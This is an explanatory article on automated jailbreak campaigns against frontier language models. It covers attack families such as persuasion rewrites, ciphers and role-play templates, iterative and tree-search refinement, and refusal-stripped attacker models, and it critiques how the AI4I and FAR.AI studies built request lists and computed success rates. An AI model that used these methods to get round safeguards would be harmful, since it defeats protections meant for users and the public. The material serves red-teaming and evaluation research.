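# Measuring how often frontier language models refuse harmful requests in large automated jailbreak campaigns

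## What an automated jailbreak campaign is

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what the models will help with. An automated jailbreak campaign tests those limits on a large scale. Researchers list harmful requests, use software to disguise each one, send the disguised requests to the model and count how often it gives harmful help. Other language models usually write the disguises and grade the replies, so a campaign can include hundreds of thousands of prompts, most of which no person reads.

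### Why models refuse, and what does the refusing

Much of what a capable model knows can be used for both good and harm. A model that can find a software flaw for an engineer to fix can find the same flaw for a thief, and some of the biology behind drug design would also help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore give up some usefulness for safety. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that this tradeoff is justified for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Other limits address more ordinary harms, such as fraud, harassment and disinformation.

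Safeguards are everything that stops harmful output, and most large developers have several layers of them. The first layer is training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further with rewards and penalties. OpenAI has described the scheme it used for GPT-5, which penalizes responses that violate the safety policy, more heavily if the violation is severe, and rewards safe responses according to how helpful they are. Under this scheme, a model can score well by refusing and pointing to a harmless alternative, or by giving a general answer that leaves out the dangerous part. This is one reason why a model's responses do not divide neatly into refusals and harmful help.

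Many of the filters around a model are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden requests or harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the Fable models, along with files, search results and anything else the model takes in. When a classifier flags something in one of the Claude apps, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, though Anthropic blocks some requests outright. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, concede that the filters sometimes stop harmless technical work because Anthropic prioritized robustness when tuning them. They also distinguish classifier blocks from cases where the model itself declines. Software that calls the model gets the same "refusal" label in both cases and has to check another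 field to see whether a classifier was responsible.

The last layer applies to accounts. OpenAI runs extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an individual user can lose all access to the company's models after a clear violation, and an organisation can lose its access after repeated violations.

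A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it would refuse if asked plainly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes jailbreaks as prompts that get around refusal training, and OpenAI tested them on the model without its production filters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, uses the word more broadly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) for any technique that gets past the safeguards as a whole. A prompt that the model would answer but a filter blocks can therefore count as a jailbreak in OpenAI's test but not in FAR.AI's.

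A campaign also needs to check that the model would refuse the request if somebody asked plainly, because otherwise the disguise made no difference. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, therefore also measured how the models responded to the undisguised requests.

### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose the list includes a request for help with defrauding a bank's customers. This plain statement of what the attacker wants is the harmful request, which some studies call an intent, a goal or a behaviour. The target model, the one under test, would very probably refuse the request if it were sent unchanged. The campaign software instead gives it to an attacker model, which writes prompts for the target. The attacker is often an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and alter) whose refusals have been removed,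 because an ordinary model might decline to take part.

The attacker model rewrites the request so that its purpose is harder to recognise, and the software sends the new prompt to the target, which counts as one query. An in-loop scorer, a fast judge that runs during the attack, then rates the target's response. If the rating is low and the attack is adaptive, the attacker model receives the response, revises the prompt and tries again, up to a limit the researchers set beforehand. In a static attack, the prompts stay the same whatever the target responds. In both cases, the whole run of one attack on one request counts as one attempt, however many queries it takes.

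An adaptive attempt ends when the scorer registers a success or the queries run out. Fast scorers make mistakes, so in careful campaigns stricter judges, often a panel of language models, recheck the apparent successes and decide whether each response really helps with the original request. The opening of a response is an unreliable sign of this, because a response that starts with an apology may still contain everything the attacker wanted, and one that starts cheerfully may contain nothing useful.

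The software then logs the request and its category, the attack, the number of queries, the text of the response and each judge's verdict. Because the verdicts are stored separately, researchers can later recompute every rate under a looser or stricter rule, such as agreement from three of five judges or from all five, without sending the target any new prompts.

Timm and colleagues run a fixed attack over many requests in the same field, rather than taking the requests one at a time. They want to find out whether the attack works as a reusable tool.

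### Counting: 100 requests

In a hypothetical campaign, researchers run one adaptive attack once on each of 100 harmful requests, making 100 attempts of up to three queries each. Eight attempts end in harmful help, five on the first query, two on the second and one on the third. The other 92 use all three queries without success.

In 80 of those 92, the target's final response is a refusal. The other 12 responses neither refuse nor give harmful help. Six discuss bank fraud in terms too general to be of use to a criminal, four answer a different question because the disguise distorted the request, and two break off before saying anything substantive. Timm and colleagues had FAR.AI's human graders mark generic answers, and answers that missed the original goal, as "not jailbroken".

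The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. The refusal rate is the share of attempts that the target declined, here 80%. Subtracting the ASR from 100% gives the share of attempts that failed, 92%, which is higher than the refusal rate because 12 attempts failed without being refused. The two figures match only when every response is either a refusal or a success.

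The word "tries" can also mislead, because one attempt can take several queries. Of the eight successful attempts, five took one query each, two took two each, and one took three, for a total of 12. The 92 failures took 276, so the target received 288 queries. The researchers then run a second attack on the same 100 requests. It succeeds on six, including four on which the first attack had already succeeded.

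| What counts as a try | Successes | Tries | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, first attack only | 8 | 288 | 2.8% |
| One attempt, first attack only | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| One attempt, both attacks | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| One request, broken by either attack | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The model is the same in every row, but the second attack had a lower success rate per attempt and a higher one per request. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. Some publishers state the unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, gives its misuse scores as the "chance of a break within one attempt".

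### From hand-written prompts to campaigns

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them on forums, social media and chat servers, where others improved them. Developers patch the prompts that circulate widely, so these work less well over time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one model to write test prompts for another ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults). More automatic attacks followed, but researchers often chose their own requests and scoring methods, so their success rates were hard to compare. HarmBench (2024), by Mantas Mazeika, Long Phan and colleagues, supplied a standard set of harmful behaviours and a standard way of scoring responses, so that researchers could compare different attacks and models on the same test.

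The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 applied that idea on a much larger scale. By November 2026, Gray Swan had 78 model reports and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, with public competitions supplying attacks for its tests. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that includes an adversarial test of refusals. Campaigns have grown partly because small tests cover too little, since 100 requests spread over 55 kinds of harm come to fewer than two of each. Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model gives harmful help in one attempt out of 500, 100 independent attempts will miss the problem about four times in five, while 5,000 should turn up around ten cases. Large samples also help to separate models with similar rates, provided that somebody runs the same test on all of them. According to FAR.AI, safeguards were seldom compared this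 way until recently, and developers instead described their defences in their own terms and usually compared a model with its own predecessor, which can show that the model has improved but not how it compares with a competitor's.

### The AI4I study

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), in Turin, published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* on June 15, 2026. Nicola Franco led the work at the institute's AI Security Lab. The researchers wanted to measure the "residual jailbreak surface", which AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) describes as the set of weaknesses that attackers can still reach despite all the safety measures in a current model. They used HackAgent, the lab's open-source software for automated attacks, to test two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten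 categories, from cybersecurity to child safety. The campaign produced hundreds of thousands of attack attempts.

A later revision added a third Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, and replaced the panel of three judge models with a panel of five, at least four of which had to agree for an attempt to count as a success. All three Anthropic models faced two of the attack methods on the full list, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. In those attempts, Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest ASR, at 8.19%.

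### The FAR.AI study

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026, after two rounds of testing in the weeks of June 29 and July 13. Timm and colleagues tested seven models from four developers: Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.3 and 4.5 from SpaceXAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind. They accessed every model through its developer's API, where filters can block harmful requests in addition to the model's own training. Their 360 requests cover only the most serious kinds of misuse, which are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. They tried 1,500 static attacks, most of them random combinations of known techniques, and ran the full list of requests only with attacks that passed smaller trials. The testing still required several hundred thousand prompts.

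Unlike AI4I, FAR.AI wanted to estimate what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most requests in a field. FAR.AI set the threshold at 75%. A technique that works only occasionally would add to the ASR in the AI4I study but would not count as a universal jailbreak. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models.

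## How the list of harmful requests is built

An attack success rate depends on the requests as well as the model. A list padded with questions that are safe to answer will produce a different rate from a list of requests for weapon designs. A list with five times as many requests about one kind of harm as about another will also produce a different rate from a balanced list. AI4I and FAR.AI built their lists very differently.

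### Where the requests come from

AI4I's 7,826 requests fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories, which range in size from 28 requests (environmental damage) to 599 (physical harm). In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) calls the list "curated" and says its uneven sizes reflect "the distribution of documented harm types". Franco does not say who documented those harms, who or what wrote the requests, or whether anybody checked them.

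The documentation for AI4I's software supplies some of the missing details. HackAgent's *Selecting intent categories* names an existing benchmark, OmniSafeBench-MM, as the source of both the categories and the requests, and the category sizes on that page add up to exactly 7,826. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) built *OmniSafeBench-MM* to test models that accept images as well as text. They defined each subcategory, picked representative topics by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn these into requests, phrased as questions, commands or statements. When GPT-4o's output was unsatisfactory, they switched to another model, such as DeepSeek-Chat. The process they describe does not include review by subject experts.

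Jia and colleagues' list has nine categories and 50 subcategories. AI4I's list has one more category, child safety, whose five subcategories account for the whole difference between the two lists. AI4I presumably added this category, but Franco does not say where its 747 requests came from.

The subcategory sizes also fit poorly with Franco's explanation. Twenty-four subcategories have between 28 and 30 requests, and the other 31 have at least 113. There are 30 requests about misinformation but 384 about political propaganda, and 30 about phishing or ransomware but 132 about animal abuse. These sizes look more like the result of a quota of 30 per subcategory, with extra requests added to some later, than a count of documented harms. Results for the small subcategories are also more volatile. Under a single attack, one more success among 30 requests raises the success rate by 3.3 percentage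 points, compared with less than 0.2 points among the 599 requests on physical harm.

Timm and colleagues describe FAR.AI's requests in much more detail. They compiled two lists of 180 requests each, spread evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Requests on the DeepHarm list are for specific technical information and don't state a purpose. Requests on the Propensity list are less technical and plainly malicious.

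### Requests that stay harmful without a stated purpose

Many jailbreaks reframe a request, and one of the easiest ways to do this is to leave out the incriminating part. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd. Without the stated purpose, this is an ordinary question about getting a gun, and a model that answers it has not necessarily done anything wrong. Counting that answer as a successful jailbreak might record a safeguard failure where there was none. The researchers therefore wanted DeepHarm to contain requests for information that is dangerous in itself and has little legitimate use, so that no rewording could make a full answer harmless.

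The researchers divided each domain into six subdomains and wrote a short description and two example requests for each subdomain. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, produced 15 candidates per subdomain, or 450 in all. The same model then revised them in up to three rounds to remove filler, stated intentions and anything that suggested a legitimate use. Three other models rated the results for technical viability and potential for misuse. These were also open-weight, because proprietary models often refused to rate the requests. The researchers reviewed the cases where the three models disagreed and chose six requests per subdomain.

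The requests were not chosen to be as catastrophic as possible. Safeguards may recognise extreme scenarios more easily, and a list of only such scenarios would miss much of what a malicious user might want.

Two outside experts then rated every DeepHarm request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond ordinary dual-use concerns (about information with both legitimate and harmful uses), and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. If a request failed on any point, the researchers revised it using the experts' suggestions.

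The experts largely agreed about biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats. They disagreed more about whether chemistry and explosives requests were viable and how harmful they were, though in most cases both experts still gave at least a medium rating. They noted that a request with no stated intent is easier to read as dual-use, and in these two fields the same materials and procedures are often used in industry, teaching and safety work. Leaving out the intent means an attack can't succeed merely by hiding it, but it also removes the clearest evidence that the person asking means harm.

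Propensity partly makes up for this. For chemistry, biology and cyber, the researchers started with existing datasets and kept only the requests that the datasets' creators had labelled maximally unsafe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected from these and wrote similar requests for the other two domains. The researchers did not have experts review the list because they considered its requests less technical and more obviously harmful.

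A universal jailbreak has to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. An attack that succeeded on all 36 DeepHarm requests about chemistry would still need 18 from Propensity, so a few ambiguous requests would not be enough to make an attack universal. They could, however, bring an attack that was already close up to the threshold.

### Testing the undisguised requests

To imitate a user who keeps repeating a question, FAR.AI's researchers sent each of the 360 undisguised requests ten times to the newest model they had from each developer. If any of the ten responses gave harmful help, they counted the model as complying with the request.

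None of the four models complied with any Propensity request. On DeepHarm, Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 180 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15, of which seven were radiological or nuclear. An attack that gets Grok 4.5 to answer one of those 15 has not achieved much, since asking repeatedly would have been enough. But an attack that succeeded only on those seven, out of 72, would still be far short of 54.

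In a separate check, Timm and colleagues asked the models to label each request as harmful or harmless without answering it. They recorded 1,439 of the 1,440 labels as "harmful", but they also counted a blocked or refused labelling attempt as "harmful", which weakens the result. Anthropic's API had blocked every undisguised request to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything, so Fable 5's perfect score may reflect the filter more than the model's own judgement.

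Franco reports no such baseline for the AI4I list. The study gives five examples of successful attacks on Opus 4.8, but Franco states that none of those requests succeeds when asked plainly. Sending all 7,826 requests once, undisguised, to all three Anthropic models would take 23,478 queries, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of attempts in the campaign.

### Content validity

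Models and their filters also refuse some harmless requests, so a refusal does not prove that a plain request was harmful. When a model answers many plain requests, either its safeguards are weak or the requests were not harmful.

The second explanation is a problem of content validity, which is how well the items on a test represent what the test is supposed to measure. Every request in a jailbreak test should be one that a model can fulfil only by doing something its safeguards ought to prevent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published lists can fail this requirement badly. Its main example is a set of 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

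Chu and colleagues set out to improve on earlier lists, one of which contained 24 requests about bombs. They drew up 16 categories of violation from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and collected ten questions for each, some from older lists and some newly generated. Two annotators checked that every question belonged in its category. Yet when the researchers put the questions to models without a jailbreak, success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rates reached 80% to 94%.

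Chu and colleagues inferred from their baseline results that no model fully resisted forbidden questions. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that a model could answer many of them without violating the policies, on any reasonable reading. Some of the adult-content questions were about how to use dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten questions on political activities with OpenAI's policy. They found one question that would clearly violate the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without naming a candidate or a cause, so a model could respond with a bland template or ask for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,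 and presented the result as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

Only one of the 16 categories has a published question-by-question analysis, so the exact number of bad questions is unknown. Weak safeguards probably explain part of the baseline too, since these were older and smaller models. But weak safeguards alone do not easily explain why a model would refuse most of the list yet answer nearly everything about adult content. The two annotators had approved all 160 questions, which suggests that reviewers need to check whether a helpful answer would break the rule, as well as whether the question fits a forbidden topic.

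The same doubt applies to part of the AI4I list. According to HackAgent, it has 372 requests under legal advice, 321 under medical advice, 308 under government decision support and 290 under financial advice. Together these make 1,291 requests, or 16.5% of the list. People often ask chatbots about their health, money and legal problems, and a careful answer breaks no obvious rule. The 384 requests about political propaganda are also worth checking, given what Chouldechova and colleagues found in a similar category. The labels are only weak evidence, though, since a request filed under medical advice may ask for something dangerous. There is much less doubt about subcategories such as malware generation and child trafficking.

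Harmless requests would probably lower AI4I's attack success rates, the opposite of their effect on Chu and colleagues' baselines. AI4I's judges should not find a sensible answer to an innocent legal question harmful, so such a request would almost always count as a failed attack. Under tree search, an adaptive attack that develops the most promising of many candidate prompts, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help on 667 of the 7,826 requests, or 8.5%. In the extreme case where none of the 1,291 advice requests could lead to a harmful answer, the rate on the remaining 6,535 requests would be 10.2%.

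### How the mix of categories affects the rate

The number of requests in each category would matter even if every request belonged on the list. The table combines HackAgent's category sizes with the success rates that Franco reports for tree search against two of the models.

| Category | Requests | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 988 | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| Privacy and data | 504 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
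| Safety and physical harm | 877 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Criminal and economic | 1,017 | 11.5% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 725 | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| Information and political manipulation | 534 | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Content and cultural | 537 | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Intellectual property | 304 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Decision and cognitive | 1,593 | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Child safety | 747 | 18.6% | 5.5% |
| **Pooled rate** | 7,826 | 8.52% | 8.75% |
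| **Plain average of the ten rates** | | 8.35% | 7.84% |

The pooled rate is total successes divided by total requests, which gives 667 out of 7,826 for Opus 4.8 and 685 out of 7,826 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 looks slightly worse on this measure, but Opus 4.8 looks worse on the plain average of the ten category rates.

Most of the reversal comes from the decision and cognitive category, which contains all four kinds of advice discussed above. It has 20% of the requests, so it gets 20% of the weight in the pooled rate but only 10% in the plain average. Fable 5.1 had 93 more successful attacks than Opus 4.8 in this category, but only 18 more over the whole list. Without the category, the pooled rates would be 9.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The order of the two models therefore depends on the part of the list whose content is most open to question. However, the advice requests may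 not be responsible for the difference, because the category also includes 114 requests about psychological manipulation, where Fable 5.1 did especially badly.

Giving every category the same weight makes the result depend on how the categories are chosen. If AI4I had kept the nine categories of OmniSafeBench-MM and left out child safety, the plain averages would be 7.2% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8 would again have the lower rate. Both gaps in the table are also small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest rate of the three models whether the results are pooled (5.0%) or averaged across categories (4.6%).

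The pooled rate is the chance that an attack succeeds on a request picked at random from this list. The plain average is more suitable for readers who consider the ten kinds of harm equally important. To estimate how often a model would comply with harmful requests in actual use, researchers would need to weight each category by how often people make such requests. A company choosing a model for a children's app would have good reason to ignore all three figures and look at the child-safety row.

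Comparing the rows with each other is riskier. Opus 4.8's rate is nearly four times as high for child safety as for privacy, but the child-safety requests may be easier to disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current tests do not calibrate difficulty across kinds of harm, which they compare to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. In its search for universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI avoids the weighting problem by using the same number of requests in each domain and calculating each domain's success rate separately.

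## How the attacks are generated and run

AI4I tested its 7,826 requests with up to four families of attack. Each family samples one or more disguised versions of a request, sends them to the target model, and stops according to a rule. The families differ in how many prompts they may sample and in whether the target's responses influence the next prompt.

### Four ways to sample prompts

The simplest family, h4rm3l, is named after a 2025 paper by Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues that presented a language for building attacks from small text transformations. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco used six fixed transformations, including an encoding, a cipher and a role-play template. The attack is static, so each request produces six attempts of one query each.

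The second family, PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), uses an attacker model to rewrite the request with a persuasion strategy such as an appeal to authority. Zeng, Lin and colleagues introduced the method in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which lists 40 techniques from social science. The attacker never receives the target's response, and Franco describes the attack as "one-shot".

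*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which adds feedback to the attack. A judge scores each response from the target model. If the response is not a jailbreak, the attacker model receives its own prompt, the response and the score, and writes a new prompt. AI4I allowed 12 rounds of this in each of eight parallel streams.

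TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), described in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024), extends PAIR from a single chain of prompts to a branching search. The attacker writes several variations of the current prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request. The software sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses. If none is a jailbreak, the attacker writes the next set of variations from only the highest-scoring prompts.

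Mehrotra and colleagues also tested which parts of this procedure matter. Against GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests and averaged 22.5 queries per request. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to compensate for sending fewer queries. Without the check for drifting prompts, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. In that test, success depended on how the search selected prompts as well as on the number of prompts.

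| Family | What it learns from the target | Maximum queries per attempt | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | Nothing | 1 | After the query |
| PAP | Nothing that changes the wording | 1, or possibly 5 | After the last prompt, or at an apparent success |
| PAIR | The response and its score | 12, or possibly 96 | At an apparent success, or after 12 rounds |
| TAP | The responses and scores on each branch | 24, or possibly 96 | At an apparent success, or after three levels |

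### How many queries an attempt can take

One TAP search can send the target at most 24 queries. AI4I set the depth to 3, the width to 4 and the branching factor to 3, so the search has three levels, keeps at most four prompts after each level, and writes three variations of every prompt it keeps. The first level has three prompts. The search can keep all three, which gives nine prompts at the second level. It can keep four of those, which gives 12 at the third level and a total of 3 + 9 + 12 = 24. The search sends fewer queries if the evaluator discards some prompts or the search succeeds early.

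AI4I may have run more than one search per request. HackAgent's default *TAP* settings have the same depth, width and branching factor as AI4I's, but also include four parallel searches, which would raise the maximum to 96. Franco does not say how many parallel searches the campaign used.

PAIR has a similar ambiguity. If all eight streams work on the same request, 12 rounds in each come to 96 queries. But according to the reference page for the PAIR code, HackAgent runs the streams "one per goal", which would mean that each stream handles a different request and each request gets at most 12 queries.

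Even "one-shot" persuasion may take several queries. By default, HackAgent's Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) attack tries five persuasion techniques in turn and stops when a judge registers a success. If AI4I kept that default, its PAP results measure the best of up to five prompts.

These maximums help explain why Franco writes of "hundreds of thousands of attempts" when the attempts in the results table add up to only 148,980. The larger figure makes sense if it refers to queries. With one search per TAP attempt, 12 queries per PAIR attempt and one query for every other attempt, the campaign could have sent up to about 778,000 queries, or about 3.2 million under the higher limits.

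The six static h4rm3l transformations account for 93,912 of the 148,980 attempts (63%) but only 97 of the campaign's 3,217 confirmed jailbreaks.

### An attacker that does not refuse

PAP, PAIR and TAP all need an attacker model that will write jailbreaks. The guide to HackAgent's *PAIR* warns that some attacker models, such as Claude, may refuse. If the attacker refused, the target would receive no real attack but the software would still log a failed attempt, which would make the target look more robust than it was.

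AI4I therefore used open-weight models with their refusals removed, and ran them on its own hardware. It used a version of Qwen3-32B to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some months later, it tested Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Franco changed the attacker because the first one was no longer the strongest available. An attacker that never refuses can still write poor prompts, so every rate in the study depends on the attacker as well as the target.

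### Results by family

The table gives Franco's counts of panel-confirmed jailbreaks and attempts, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Target model | TAP | PAIR | PAP | h4rm3l | Total confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 1,315 |
| Fable 5 | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | 620 |
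| Fable 5.1 | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) | Not run | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) | Not run | 1,282 |

Tree search (TAP) had the highest success rate against all three models. It produced about 12 times as many confirmed jailbreaks as persuasion (PAP) against Fable 5 and nearly three times as many against Opus 4.8, but only 15% more against Fable 5.1.

The study's table lists 685 successes against Fable 5.1 for TAP and 597 for PAP, the persuasion attack, although Franco calls persuasion the strongest attack on that model in one passage. Franco also writes that the confirmed jailbreaks "come almost entirely" from adaptive attacks. This is fair for Fable 5, where TAP and PAIR produced 92% of them, but less so for Opus 4.8, where they produced 76%. It is wrong for Fable 5.1, where PAP, which does not adapt, produced 47%.

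Another figure in the text is probably left over from an earlier version of the study. Franco's conclusion gives "89% resisted" for the most successful attack on Opus 4.8, but that attack's success rate was 8.52%, so 91.5% of the attempts failed. The earlier version also gave 89%, but it required only two of three judges to confirm a success and counted 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 instead of 1,315.

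The rates for h4rm3l are very low, partly because Franco counts each request six times in the denominator, once for each transformation. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the static attacks would have broken 1.0% of the requests, far below TAP's 8.52%.

Franco's results support the claim that six well-known transformations, applied one at a time, now achieve almost nothing against two Anthropic models. Franco draws the broader conclusion that obfuscation alone "is no longer a viable attack against frontier models". However, Doumbouya and colleagues designed h4rm3l for combining transformations, and most of FAR.AI's static attacks are random combinations of known techniques.

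Franco also concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones "decisively", but the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of sending more prompts. If each attempt ran one search, TAP could have sent Opus 4.8 up to 187,824 queries, so its 667 successes amount to a rate of at least 0.36% per query. PAP's rate was 3.0% per query if each attempt used one prompt, or at least 0.6% if each used up to five. PAP's persuasion prompts may therefore have succeeded more often per query than TAP's. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need to give PAP the same number of queries as TAP.

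### Early successes and longer searches

According to Franco, attacks that succeed usually do so within the first one or two steps, so further iterations help the attacker little. If so, a campaign could save queries by ending searches early, since failed searches use most of them. Mehrotra and colleagues report similar earlier advice from PAIR's designers, who recommended dividing a fixed number of queries among many runs of three queries each rather than using them all in one long run.

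The finding that successes come early is less informative for TAP than for PAIR. TAP's search has only three levels, and the first two can contain 12 of its 24 queries. If every query had the same small chance of success, about half of the successes would come in those two levels. In PAIR, the first two rounds are only a sixth of the total.

Franco's counts are also hard to check. Franco reports 247 early successes out of 477 in one case and 364 out of 670 in another, but neither 477 nor 670 matches a confirmed total in the results table, which lists 667, 393 and 685 for TAP.

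The stopping rule is a larger problem because the software does not resume the search when the panel rejects a response that the in-loop scorer had registered as a success. Franco reports that the panel confirmed 15.5% of the apparent successes in PAIR attempts on Opus 4.8. The panel confirmed 333, so the scorer must have registered about 2,150 apparent successes in 4,346 attempts. About 1,800 attempts, or 42% of the total, therefore stopped because of a response that the panel rejected. Some of these might have succeeded in a later round, so PAIR's 7.66% success rate could be too low, and the recorded timing of successes is skewed towards the early rounds.

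Tree search had fewer of these false stops, but they were unevenly distributed across the models. By the same calculation, about 560 TAP attempts on Opus 4.8 ended with a response that the panel rejected, compared with about 260 on Fable 5 and 45 on Fable 5.1. Qwen3.7 Max scored the responses from the first two models, but in the later round, on Fable 5.1, Franco had the attacker model score them itself. Franco writes, correctly, that this change affects which branches the search explores and not the final judging, but it also affects how many searches run to the end. TAP succeeded only 18 fewer times on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1, so the two models would have been level if about 3% of the 560 interrupted searches on Opus 4.8 had gone on to succeed.

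Longer searches have also done well elsewhere. Mehrotra and colleagues used a depth of 10, a width of 10 and a branching factor of 4, which allows up to 340 queries. TAP sent Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, an average of 116 queries per request and succeeded on 60% of the requests. That average is nearly five times the maximum for a single search at AI4I's settings. A deeper search might break Opus 4.8 more often. AI4I's results can't rule this out because its searches stopped after three levels, and the TAP result doesn't show it because the models, requests and judges were different.

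Searching deeper would take many more queries. About 6,600 TAP attempts on Opus 4.8 ended without even an apparent success, and each extra level could add 12 queries to each of these, or about 79,000 in total.

### Interrupted and missing runs

PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 but only 27 for Fable 5, because a bug in the code that directs prompts to the target stopped the Fable 5 run partway through. Fable 5 has no PAIR results for the five categories from political manipulation to child safety.

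Franco calls Fable 5's PAIR results a lower bound. This is correct for the number of jailbreaks, since finishing the run could only have added to the 177, but not for the 4.70% success rate. The denominator also excludes the missing requests, so the full rate could be higher or lower. Success rates can vary widely by category. In TAP's results against Opus 4.8, the categories missing from Fable 5's PAIR run include both the highest rate, 18.6% for child safety, and the lowest, 3.3% for intellectual property.

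The campaign also ran out of credit at one point. A query sent to a commercial model without credit returns an error. Unless researchers remove or repeat these attempts, the errors look the same as successful resistance in the totals.

AI4I never launched h4rm3l against Fable 5.1, and it abandoned PAIR against that model because of the cost. Each round of PAIR takes three model calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the scorer. Twelve rounds on all 7,826 requests would take up to about 280,000 calls with one stream per request, or 2.25 million with eight streams.

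The gaps make each model's overall jailbreak rate misleading. Dividing all confirmed jailbreaks by all attempts gives 2.0% for Opus 4.8, 0.9% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's rate is higher mostly because the other two models also faced nearly 47,000 static attempts each. Franco bases the three-way comparisons on TAP and PAP alone.

### The TEMPEST replication

Reported success rates have been far higher in other automated campaigns. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten models from eight developers with TEMPEST, an attack published earlier that year by Zhou and Arel. TEMPEST also searches a tree, but its branches are conversations. The attacker model opens several conversations at once, and an evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. The software drops the weaker conversations and continues the others, changing strategy when the target resists. The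 attack stops when a response scores 10.

Young describes the test as covering 1,000 harmful behaviours with over 97,000 queries. The 1,000 behaviours are 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, each tried on ten models. The 97,501 queries include calls to the attacker and the evaluator, and the target models received 31,208 prompts. In the terms used for AI4I's campaign, this was 1,000 attempts averaging 31 queries each.

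| Target model | ASR per request | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 8,038 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 7,974 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 |

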